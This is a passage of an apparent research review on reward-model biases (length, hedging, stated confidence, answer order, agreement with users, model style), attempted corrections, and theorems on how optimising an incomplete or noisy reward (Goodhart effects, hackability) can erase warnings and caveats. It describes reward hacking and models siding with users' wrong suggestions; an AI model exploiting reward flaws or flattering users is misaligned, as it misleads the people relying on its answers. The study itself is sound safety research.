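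The researchers then trained the reward models further on extra pairs in which the edited version always lost. Miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0, with little change on a general benchmark. The retraining halved the gap in overall rates but removed less than a fifth of the disagreements. Most of the remaining disagreements are about which pairs the edited version should win, and labelling it the loser every time can't teach that. People chose about half of the agreeable versions, so some of the added labels presumably contradicted their preferences.

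### Length, and a correction that overshot

Fein and colleagues tested length with school mathematics problems, where an answer can be made longer without becoming less correct. For each problem they compared a wrong answer (184 words on average) with a correct one (171 words) and with a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model unaffected by length would rank the two correct versions above the wrong answer equally often.

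DeBERTa, an older reward model from 2023, ranked the short correct answer first 49.5% of the time and the padded one 83.7% of the time. It could not recognise correct mathematics and relied on length instead. The four newer models ranked the short correct answer first 75 to 85% of the time, but did worse when it was padded. A model from the Allen Institute for AI had the largest drop, from 81.2% to 56.2%. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the earlier preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can create the opposite bias. Some of the penalty may have been fair, because a small language model wrote the padding and may have written it badly.

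Across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, however, all four newer models tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. Longer answers there may be better, or the models may reward length in conversation and penalise it in mathematics. Either way, a researcher who looked only at correlations would have concluded that these models favour long answers and missed the padded solutions that scored below wrong ones.

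### Removing a direction from the model

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct the biases without retraining. A reward model converts a question and answer into a long list of numbers and computes the score from that list. They averaged the lists for answers with an attribute, such as padding, and subtracted the average for answers without it. The result, scaled to a length of one, is a direction $p$ that roughly corresponds to the attribute. Researchers call this a linear probe. For each new answer, with its list of numbers $h$, they removed the part that lies along the probe:

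$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the removal, which is complete at $\alpha = 1$. If the model computes its score as a weighted sum of $h$ with weights $v$, the correction changes the score by $-\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(v \cdot p)$. The term $v \cdot p$ is the model's weight on the attribute, so complete removal sets this weight to zero. That is sensible for padding in mathematics, but less obviously right for an attribute that should count in some answers and not in others.

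The table shows how padding or hedging a correct answer changed the rate at which it was ranked above a wrong one, in percentage points, before and after the correction. The padding figures come from mathematics, and the hedging figures are averages over four question sets in mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge.

| Reward model | Padded | Padded, corrected | Hedged | Hedged, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
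| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | −9.4 | +3.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | −30.6 | +1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | −23.1 | −1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | −22.6 | −0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | −27.1 | −0.8 |

The correction removed most of the effect of length in four of the models and did little for the fifth. It stopped DeBERTa from favoring answers by length but didn't restore the ability to judge mathematics that length had replaced, and the model's accuracy on padded answers dropped to 46.6%.

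Improving the overall ranking of answers is harder. Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and had the reward models pick the best. Removing the length probe raised the average accuracy of the picks from 62.1% to 62.8%. The models clearly had a length bias, but it accounted for few of the wrong picks.

### Hedges and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues tested hedging by placing "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a short answer. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. The reward models they tested usually ranked plain answers above hedged ones, whether or not the answer was right. On mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. It scored a hedged wrong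 answer above the same answer without the hedge 0.7% of the time.

The penalty on hedging seems to have hidden useful information. On a set of general knowledge questions, the same model scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version 98.8% of the time when it could identify the right answer, and 87.2% of the time when it couldn't. After the correction removed the blanket penalty, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%, so the model scored the hedged version higher mainly on questions it would have got wrong. The pattern was weaker in mathematics, where the corrected figures were 59.9% and 50.8%.

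Raters' preferences seem unlikely to explain so large a penalty. Zhou and colleagues found only a slight bias against hedges in preference data, which would seldom let a wrong answer beat a hedged right one. The phrases in the test may differ from those in the data, and a hedge takes up much more of a one-line answer than of a full reply. Still, the reward models appear to have learned a consistent penalty from a slight bias.

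Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, edited confidence more directly. To pairs of better and worse answers from RewardBench, an earlier benchmark for reward models, they added a line stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They drew high scores at random from 7 to 10 and low ones from 0 to 3. The reward model ArmoRM received the same answers with only this number changed.

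When two versions of an answer differed only in stated confidence, ArmoRM scored the more confident one higher for 97% of the better answers and 87% of the worse ones. The researchers then gave every better answer a low confidence number and every worse answer a high one. ArmoRM's rate of picking the better answer fell from 92% without the numbers to 41% with them, which shows that its preference for confidence was large enough to outweigh most differences in quality between the answers.

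The effect varies between models. Leng and colleagues ran the same test on Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chatbot trained directly on preference pairs that can also score answers. It scored the confident version higher about 59% of the time for worse answers and 60% for better ones. Reversing the confidence numbers lowered its accuracy from 75% to 64%. Not all the answers that RewardBench labels as worse are factually wrong, so the experiment measures how much models reward confidence in worse answers, not specifically in false ones.

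### Rewarding confidence only in good answers

Leng and colleagues propose two corrections, both named after PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO-M continues the training of the reward model. It takes a better and a worse answer, makes a confident and an unconfident version of each, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{better, high}} - r_{\text{better, low}}\big) - \log \sigma\big(r_{\text{worse, low}} - r_{\text{worse, high}}\big)$$

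where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The first term falls as the model gives more credit for confidence in the better answer, and the second falls as it gives more credit for doubt in the worse one. The loss teaches the model that the value of confidence depends on the answer, which a single weight on confidence can't express.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores while the policy trains. The procedure removes the stated confidence from the answer, scores what is left, and then computes

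$$r = \hat{r} + 2\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})\,(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the score without the confidence line, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above the average and states a confidence of 0.9 gains 0.8 points. An answer one point below the average with the same confidence loses 0.8, but it would gain 0.6 by stating 0.2.

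Both methods reduced the average gap between the trained chatbots' stated confidence and their accuracy. With PPO-M, the gap for a Llama 3 model on school mathematics was 6.44 percentage points smaller than after ordinary training, and accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Neither method needs verified answers, which makes them easier to apply. Instead, they count an answer as good if raters chose it or the reward model scored it highly. Raters miss most factual errors in ordinary answers, so on questions that neither raters nor the model can check, both methods would reward confidence in any answer that sounds good.

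Fein and colleagues tried their probe on a similar problem. They added low, medium or high confidence to correct answers, then measured the correlation between the confidence level each reward model scored highest and whether the model could identify the right answer. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence probes completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, complete removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, and removing half left it near 0.35. The second model's response to confidence was partly informed, so removing it completely discarded useful information along with the bias.

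### Answer order, agreement and house style

Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between positions A and D in multiple-choice questions and found that every reward model was more accurate with it in some positions than in others. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other models tended to favour the first. They class this bias as one that the probe can remove. That holds for DeBERTa, where the standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in mathematics. But Skywork-Qwen-0.6B only went from 17.2 to 16.0, and Skywork-Llama-8B did not improve.

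To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers selected questions that a model answered correctly, then added a sentence in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models then favored the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. The same model had ranked the right answer first without the suggestion, so these failures come from the weight it gave the user's opinion rather than from ignorance.

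Removing the agreement probe reduced such errors for some models and question sets, but it usually also stopped the models from accepting good suggestions. In mathematics, the AllenAI model's rate of adopting correct suggestions on questions it would otherwise have got wrong fell from 96.3% to 27.6%, while its rate of accepting wrong suggestions rose from 75.6% to 88.7%. Users who offer an answer are often right, so a model that gave their suggestions no weight would lose useful information. The model needs to recognize when the user is wrong, and no fixed weight on agreement lets it do that.

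The last bias is for or against the style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, Fein and colleagues calculated how probable each answer was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this figure with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in either direction, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A reward model may therefore score text slightly higher if it reads like Qwen's, for example, or lower if it reads like Llama's. Unlike the results from editing length and hedges, this is only a correlation, and a language model whose style earns high scores may also write better answers. The researchers argue that a single probe cannot remove the effect because style is entangled with content.

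To check for side effects, they ran the corrected reward models on RewardBench 2. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the combined corrections, within the five-point margin they had set as acceptable. That margin is too wide to protect rare attributes, because a correction could erase the model's response to a useful warning and still pass.

Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the size of the scores. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging probe shrank the average gap between better and worse answers from 20.2 points to 5.2, while accuracy barely changed. The size of the gap determines how hard training pushes the policy, so a developer who applied the correction would probably also have to adjust the penalty that limits how far the policy moves.

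### What AI judges see and what they weigh

A reward model outputs a single number, so researchers must infer how it weighs attributes by editing answers and comparing the scores. They can also ask an AI judge about each attribute directly. Cao and colleagues asked their 21 judges which of two answers had more of each attribute, over 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public sources. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the answers, for a total of 182.7 million queries, and kept a judgment only if the judge picked the same answer both times.

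When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. These figures exclude two small models that picked whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. A small test with people gave a similar result. Seven raters judged 21 pairs on which the AI judges had disagreed, and they agreed with each other 57.6% of the time on the winner and 92.8% on the attributes.

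The agreement depends on discarding unstable judgements. When Cao and colleagues used only one reading of each comparison, judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7% of the time, so they no longer agreed more on attributes than on winners. Cao and colleagues had also used one of the 21 models beforehand to screen the pairs for stable judgements. The judges agree on differences that are clear enough to survive a change in the order of the answers, but their judgements of many pairs are unstable.

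Accuracy is an exception even among the steady views. The table gives figures for nine attributes across all 21 judges. Relative weight is the size of a judge's weight on an attribute divided by the average size of that judge's 87 weights, averaged over the judges. The last column shows how often the source dataset labels the answer with more of the attribute as better.

| Attribute | Agreement between judges who chose different winners | Relative weight | Share of pairs with a steady difference | Answer with more of it has the better label |
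|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5.4 | 12.6% | 39.3% |
| Correct final answer | 66.0% | 3.9 | 34.9% | 78.8% |
| Calibration | 62.4% | 1.9 | 37.7% | 75.2% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 1.2 | 40.1% | 73.7% |
| Acknowledging limitations | 92.9% | 1.0 | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Confidence | 84.4% | 0.8 | 47.2% | 65.2% |
| Verbosity | 92.5% | 0.8 | 65.4% | 58.7% |
| Hedging | 89.4% | 0.6 | 35.1% | 54.3% |
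| Formatting | 84.5% | 0.4 | 37.7% | 61.2% |

Judges who disagreed on the winner agreed on which answer was more factually accurate 64.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Judges who agreed on the winner agreed on accuracy 86.9% of the time. Agreement on which answer hedged more was 89.4% in both cases. So a judge's view of hedging has little to do with its verdict, while its view of accuracy goes along with the verdict. The judges may choose different winners because they disagree about the facts. They may also rate an answer as more accurate because they favour it, as human raters seem to do.

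The judges give weight to accuracy but have trouble detecting it. Factual accuracy itself has only a slightly above-average weight, but 11 of the 87 attributes concern correctness and share the credit for it. Those 11 have an average weight of 1.6, compared with 0.9 for the seven attributes about confidence and uncertainty.

A typical judge saw a steady difference in harmfulness in only one pair in eight, yet gave it the largest weight of any attribute, so judges don't neglect every attribute that seldom differs. The quarter of attributes with the largest weights also had fewer pairs in which two disagreeing judges both held a steady view (14.7%) than the quarter with the smallest weights (23.6%). Averaging the absolute values of the weights slightly overstates the weights of attributes that seldom differ, because noise makes weights larger in either direction. But this can't explain harmfulness's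 large weight, because its average is strongly negative when the signs are kept.

In the last column, the answer that hedged more had the better label 54.3% of the time, and the answer that acknowledged more limitations had it 58.5% of the time. These figures don't control for length or quality, and the labels come from a mixture of people, AI systems and benchmarks. Even so, they don't support the heavy penalty that reward models put on hedges.

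### Changing the weights and nothing else

Each judge's weights were stable, but the weights differed between judges. When Cao and colleagues estimated a judge's weights on separate halves of the data and adjusted for the smaller samples, the two sets correlated at 0.91 or higher for every judge. The average correlation between different judges was 0.61. It was 0.58 when they fitted every judge to the same attribute comparisons, so the weights don't differ only because judges compare answers differently on each attribute. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more to empathy than to correctness.

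These priorities help explain why judges who see the same differences reach different verdicts. When two judges both had steady views on at least 20 of the same attributes for a pair and disagreed on none of them, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time. Some of these disagreements could come from noise, from attributes outside the list, or from how large each judge thought the differences were.

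Cao and colleagues then kept every judge's attribute comparisons fixed and fitted new weights to the labels in each dataset. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting worked better than fine-tuning the judge's parameters for all four judges they tried. With all the labels, about 35,000, fine-tuning was better for three of the four. Fine-tuning can change the attribute comparisons as well as their weights, but it needs more data to do so.

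A good part of the average gain comes from RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether style distracts reward models. In the sample used, the better answer was always plain and the worse one elaborately formatted. The new weights raised agreement there from 65% to 94%, probably by penalising length and formatting. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 4.0 points. On JudgeBench, which includes many comparisons of correctness, reweighting lowered average agreement by 2.4 points, and the strongest judge, Kimi-K3, fell from 93.5% to 80.5%. Some of this loss is probably noise, because 87 weights were fitted to 463 pairs, but a weighted sum of judgements about separate attributes may also be a poor substitute for working out which answer is right.

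The gain shows that the judges' priorities differed from those behind the labels, but it doesn't show that the new priorities were better. Choosing the more verbose answer matched the label 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another, so reweighting would teach a judge to favour longer answers in the first dataset and shorter ones in the second.

### Telling neglect from excess weight

A scorer that prefers a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one may give too little weight to correctness or too much to confidence. Comparing answers that match on the visible cue, such as confidence or length, separates the two explanations. In mathematics, DeBERTa ranked correct and wrong answers of similar length no better than chance, so it neglected accuracy as well as favoring length. The newer reward models ranked 75 to 85% of matched pairs correctly, so their errors on padded and hedged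 answers come mostly from giving the cue too much weight. The same is true of their agreement with mistaken users, because that test included only questions the models could answer.

Answer order and the style of particular language models also get too much weight, since neither should count at all. Reward models score lists higher mainly because they copy human choices. Vagueness is harder to classify because the edit that makes an answer vaguer both adds topics and makes each claim less specific. A model that scores the vaguer answer higher might overvalue breadth or overlook the missing detail. AI judges weigh factual accuracy heavily, but they often perceive it differently from human raters.

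Reward models show both faults when they score hedging. They penalize hedging words heavily but give almost no weight to whether the hedge fits the answer. Readers need the hedge to fit, but fit is much harder to see than the words.

These results don't fit the simple form of the hypothesis, in which attributes that seldom differ between answers end up with no weight. Hedges are uncommon in preference data, yet reward models penalise them heavily. Numerical confidence scores are rarer still, and Leng and colleagues note that training data for reward models generally lack them. Yet adding one reversed many of ArmoRM's rankings. When training pairs contain almost no information about an attribute, they don't determine its weight, and the model treats the attribute like whatever it resembles. A high confidence score probably resembles the assured tone of answers that raters liked.

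A useful warning may be different, because it has no standard wording that a model could learn to recognize. The edits in these studies added or removed conspicuous features, and none deleted a specific warning that the reader needed.

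## Why optimisation can damage an attribute the reward leaves out

Optimising a reward that leaves out warnings can reduce them only if they compete with something the reward does count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models this competition mathematically and proves when optimising an incomplete reward lowers overall utility.

### Many attributes and one budget

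The model describes the state of the world as a list of $L$ numbers, one for each attribute a person cares about. The person's utility $U$ rises with every attribute. A resource limit, $C(s) \le 0$, restricts which states $s$ are possible. $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the limit is reached, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible level, $b_i$.

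A robot, which stands for any AI agent, changes the state step by step to raise a proxy utility. The proxy depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes and rises with each of those $J$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the proxy eventually reaches the highest value the limit allows, or grows without end if nothing caps it.

Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were higher, the robot could cut it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not yet have settled. The theorem alone doesn't show that the final state is bad, because that depends on how much the person valued what the robot removed.

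### A hundred words to share out

Suppose a chatbot has 100 words to divide between examples and caveats. Each extra word of either helps the reader less than the one before, so let the answer's value to the reader be $2\sqrt{e} + \sqrt{c}$, where $e$ and $c$ are the numbers of words spent on examples and caveats. The reward model has the first term right but leaves out the second. The chatbot starts out overcautious, with 60 words of caveats, and training moves words from caveats to examples.

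| Words of examples | Words of caveats | Reward | Value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 12.6 | 20.4 |
| 60 | 40 | 15.5 | 21.8 |
| 80 | 20 | 17.9 | 22.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 19.0 | 22.1 |
| 99 | 1 | 19.9 | 20.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Training helps the reader up to the 80/20 split, so a developer who checked only that far would conclude that the reward worked well. After that, each word moved does the reader more harm than good. By the end, the reader is slightly worse off than before training, although the reward has risen at every step.

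The damage from cutting caveats is limited because an answer can't have fewer than zero words of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further.

### When the loss has no limit

The second theorem concerns the states that are both possible and worth at least some level of utility $u$:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

Its condition is that this set is compact for every $u$. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than $u$. The theorem says that the condition holds if and only if, for any $u$, any continuous proxy that rises with each of its $J < L$ attributes, and any omitted attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that optimising the proxy is $u$-costly whenever the floor $b_k$ is below $B$. Optimisation is $u$-costly if utility ends up at $u$ or lower as the proxy approaches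 its highest value. (If the proxy only touches its highest value from time to time, utility keeps falling back to $u$ or lower.) Since $u$ can be any number, the eventual loss has no limit, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The proof in one direction resembles that of the first theorem. The states worth $u$ or more form a compact set, so one of them has the highest proxy value in that set. From there, the robot can slightly lower the omitted attribute and slightly raise a rewarded one, provided that the floor is low enough. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value than any state worth $u$ or more. A robot that pushes the proxy towards its maximum must therefore end up in a state worth less than $u$, whatever method of optimisation it uses.

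Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some $u$, then some attribute can grow or shrink without limit while the state stays worth at least $u$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a path on which the robot keeps returning to these states while the proxy rises to its maximum, so the loss is not guaranteed.

The condition fails if a word of examples and a word of caveats always have the same value and count equally towards the limit, because the robot can then swap one for the other indefinitely without any loss to the reader. Omission does damage when the swaps get worse as they continue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell capture this with an attribute's sensitivity, which is its marginal utility divided by its marginal use of the resource. Their condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks to zero, if utility and resource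 use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource per unit.

One example is a recommender system whose designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Optimising a proxy that includes only two of these eventually lowers total utility, whichever two are chosen. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a limited evaluation signal must underinvest in the qualities the signal omits.

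None of these results depends on how often the omitted attribute varies. They support the hypothesis's second claim, that optimisation damages attributes missing from the reward, but don't explain why an attribute would be missing.

### When nothing competes with the warning

The theorems assume that attributes compete for a shared resource, but a chatbot's warnings may not, because most chatbots have no fixed word limit. If the reward model favours long answers, adding a 15-word warning raises the score slightly, so training could make warnings more common even if the reward model has learned nothing about their value. Warnings could start to compete with other content for space when developers have curbed the reward model's preference for length. Some of these reward models give lower scores to padded mathematics solutions.

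A warning may also make an answer sound less confident. If the reward model gives lower scores to answers that sound less sure, the policy can earn more reward by dropping the warning, even when it has unlimited space. The policy would have the same incentive if the reward model simply gave warnings a negative weight. Stating the warning confidently could help in the first case, but no rewording would help in the second.

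Competition can also arise by accident. Reinforcement learning makes whole answers more or less likely, not individual sentences. If the starting model puts most of its warnings in short answers and the reward favours length, warnings become rarer as long answers become more common, even though long answers could include them too.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that more of every attribute is always better. This isn't true of caveats. If an answer has more caveats than its reader wants, removing some improves it, even if nothing useful takes their place.

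### Leaving out a room

Skalse and colleagues asked when leaving something out of a reward is safe. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some change of policy would raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward. Such a change only has to exist, even if training never finds it.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each room is worth 1 to the owner, but the robot earns a reward only for the attic and the bedroom. This pair of reward and true total is unhackable, because raising the reward can't lower the true total. To raise its reward, the robot must clean at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true total, while neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1. If the robot earns a reward for the attic alone, it can switch from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning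 just the attic, which raises its reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true total from 2 to 1.

The same reasoning shows exactly when leaving out a room makes the proxy hackable. If the attic and bedroom are worth 1 each, leaving out the kitchen is safe as long as the kitchen is worth no more than 1. Above that, the robot can gain reward by cleaning the attic instead of the more valuable kitchen. If the proxy leaves out both the bedroom and the kitchen, it becomes hackable once the two together are worth more than the attic. A proxy can also be hackable without leaving anything out. A proxy that counts all rooms equally is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but not if the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns twice as much reward as cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5.

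Giving the kitchen some weight may not fix the problem. The table applies Skalse and colleagues' rule to a proxy that correctly weights the attic and bedroom at 1 each but may weight the kitchen wrongly.

| True value of the kitchen | Weights on the kitchen that leave the proxy unhackable |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 1 to 2 |
| More than 2 | 2 or more |

A kitchen worth 0.5 needs no weight in the reward, but if the kitchen is worth 3, even a weight of 1.9 leaves the reward hackable, because the robot would earn more by cleaning the other two rooms instead. A vital warning is like the valuable kitchen, so its weight must exceed what the policy could earn by leaving it out.

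The weights in this table are safe only if the robot follows a fixed plan. Language models choose their words partly at random, and with randomness the weights are no longer guaranteed to be safe. Suppose again that every room is worth 1 and the robot gets no reward for the kitchen. One policy cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days out of ten, for an average reward of 0.9 and an average true value of 1.9. Another cleans only the attic, every day, for a reward of 1 and a true value of 1. Switching from the first to the second raises the average reward by 0.1 and lowers the average true value by 0.9.

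Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If all randomised policies are allowed, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only near-optimal policies doesn't avoid the problem. By this standard, almost any learned reward is hackable, including one that undervalues warnings only slightly. They acknowledge that the definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. Whether training harms warnings depends on how it actually changes the policy.

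### How much weight is enough

In the word-budget example, suppose that the reward model gives caveats a weight $w$ instead of zero, so the reward is $2\sqrt{e} + w\sqrt{c}$. The policy earns the most by using

$$c = \frac{100\,w^2}{4 + w^2}$$

words of caveats. The correct weight of 1 gives 20 words, half that weight gives 6, a quarter gives 1.5 and a tenth gives a quarter of a word. Because the reward for the first few words is so steep, even a weight of a twelfth would leave the reader no worse off than before training.

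This protection depends on the shape of the reward. If the reward gave a constant 2 points for each word of examples and a constant $w$ points for each word of caveats, the best answer would have no caveats for any $w$ below 2. In general, an attribute survives if, at its lowest level, devoting a little more of the resource to it raises the reward more than devoting the same amount elsewhere.

Real caveats also can't shrink smoothly, because a fraction of a word conveys no warning. For the policy to keep a whole sentence, the sentence's weight must exceed the reward lost by including it. Suppose that the reward model gives 0.5 points per 100 words of advice, the rate used for length in the earlier example, and that a 15-word warning replaces 15 words of advice. Including the warning then loses 0.075 points. The warning's weight was only 0.26 after raters overlooked it and regularisation halved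 its estimated weight, but that is still enough to protect it. If the warning also makes the answer sound hesitant, and this lowers the reward by 0.6 points, the total loss is 0.675 and a weight of 0.26 is too small.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model makes these thresholds gradual. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of including a sentence by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the sentence's effect on the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The table shows how often the policy would include the warning if the starting model included it half the time and the answers were otherwise the same.

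| Weight on the warning | What the warning costs | Change in reward | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 words | −0.075 | 46% | 41% | 18% |
| 0.26 | 15 words | +0.185 | 59% | 72% | 98% |
| 0 | 15 words and some confidence | −0.675 | 21% | 3% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.26 | 15 words and some confidence | −0.415 | 30% | 11% | 0.02% |

If including the warning didn't change the reward, it would appear half the time at every value of $\beta$. When the warning lowers the reward only by taking up words, a strong penalty nearly preserves it, even if the reward gives the warning itself no weight. When the warning also makes the answer less confident, the penalty only slows its disappearance.

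*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a more general version of this trade-off. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But optimising even a proxy with very little information can improve on the present if the agent's behaviour stays close enough to where it started. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

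The drift penalty limits how far the policy moves overall but doesn't protect any particular attribute, so the policy can still give up warnings if that raises the reward enough. The remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model instead holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility. Holding attributes fixed is hard in practice because the developer would need a way to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

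Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep revising the proxy. The person builds it from the attributes to which utility is currently most sensitive, lets the robot make small changes, and then chooses the attributes again. If the robot doesn't waste resources, those small changes improve utility. As caveats become scarce, utility becomes more sensitive to them, so the revised proxy should eventually include them. This assumes the person notices that the missing attribute is becoming more valuable, which may not happen if, as Casper and colleagues warn, it has vanished from the answers raters see.

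Optimisation can cause severe damage even when the reward gives every attribute a positive weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a model similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's and finds a condition under which some proxy rewards that depend on every attribute are still catastrophic. So a developer can't establish that a reward is safe just by showing that it responds to warnings.

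### Errors with nothing left out

Optimisation can also go wrong when the proxy includes everything that matters but measures it with error. Economists call this kind of failure Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

$$M = G + \xi$$

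where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is an error that is unrelated to the goal. They then ask how good the options with the highest measure really are.

An option can get a top score because it is good or because the score's error is large. Which is more likely depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, choosing more selectively keeps improving the goal, although the correlation between goal and score among the top options slowly falls to zero. If the goal has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, the goal eventually stops improving, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call weak Goodhart.

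Very large errors are much more common under a power law than under a bell curve. If the error follows a power law and the goal has an upper limit, stricter selection on the measure first improves the goal, then worsens it until the chosen options are no better than average, a failure called strong Goodhart. This can happen even when the measure correlates well with the goal. In this power-law case, with a correlation of 0.9, choosing any fewer than the top 49% of options is potentially harmful, and choosing the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. If the goal can also take extreme values, the failure may appear only under much stricter selection. In an example where both goal and error follow power laws and the goal has the thinner tail, it appeared only at about the top one in four million. If the goal has the thicker tail, the measure stays excellent however strict the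 selection.

Errors unrelated to the goal can undo the benefit of optimisation, but they can't make the chosen options worse on average than options picked at random, because a better option always has at least as good a chance of reaching any given threshold. The average can fall below that level only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has a thicker tail for worse options, and the expected goal falls without limit.

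They also simulate a recommender system in which the measure includes everything the goal does but underestimates how strongly past recommendations shape the user's preferences. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the goal, while the algorithm with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal. Getting that one number wrong was enough to cause a large failure, though they caution that such a simple example isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

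*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If the error is light-tailed and unrelated to quality, loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model. The best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by $e^{M/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty and the reward $M$ is the sum of true quality $G$ and error $\xi$. This factor equals $e^{G/\beta} \times e^{\xi/\beta}$. In the light-tailed case, the second part doesn't affect how often good answers appear, and the first makes them more common. In the heavy-tailed case, the average of the second part is infinite, and a policy can raise its reward without limit by very occasionally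 writing answers with huge errors, because the penalty for such rare changes is small.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This result is evidence against the catastrophic version of the account for current reward models, though they warn that future sources of reward could be heavy-tailed.

Their finding doesn't show that leaving out an attribute is safe. In the word-budget example, the reward is the value to the reader minus $\sqrt{c}$, so the error is $-\sqrt{c}$. This error is light-tailed, since it always lies between −10 and 0. Optimisation still does damage because the error depends on the caveats, so the policy can raise its reward by moving to answers that the reward model overrates relative to the others.

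### Sliding along a limit

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation that covers omitted attributes and other mistakes in a reward. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. These points form a solid with flat faces, and the expected reward increases steadily in one direction across it. The proxy and the true reward each have their own direction, and the angle between the two directions measures how much the rewards differ.

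Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too, until the policy reaches a face of the solid. The policy can then move only along the face, in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and this may lower the true reward. The 100-word limit works like such a face. The chatbot can add examples without cutting caveats until its answer reaches the limit, but then it has to cut caveats to add more.

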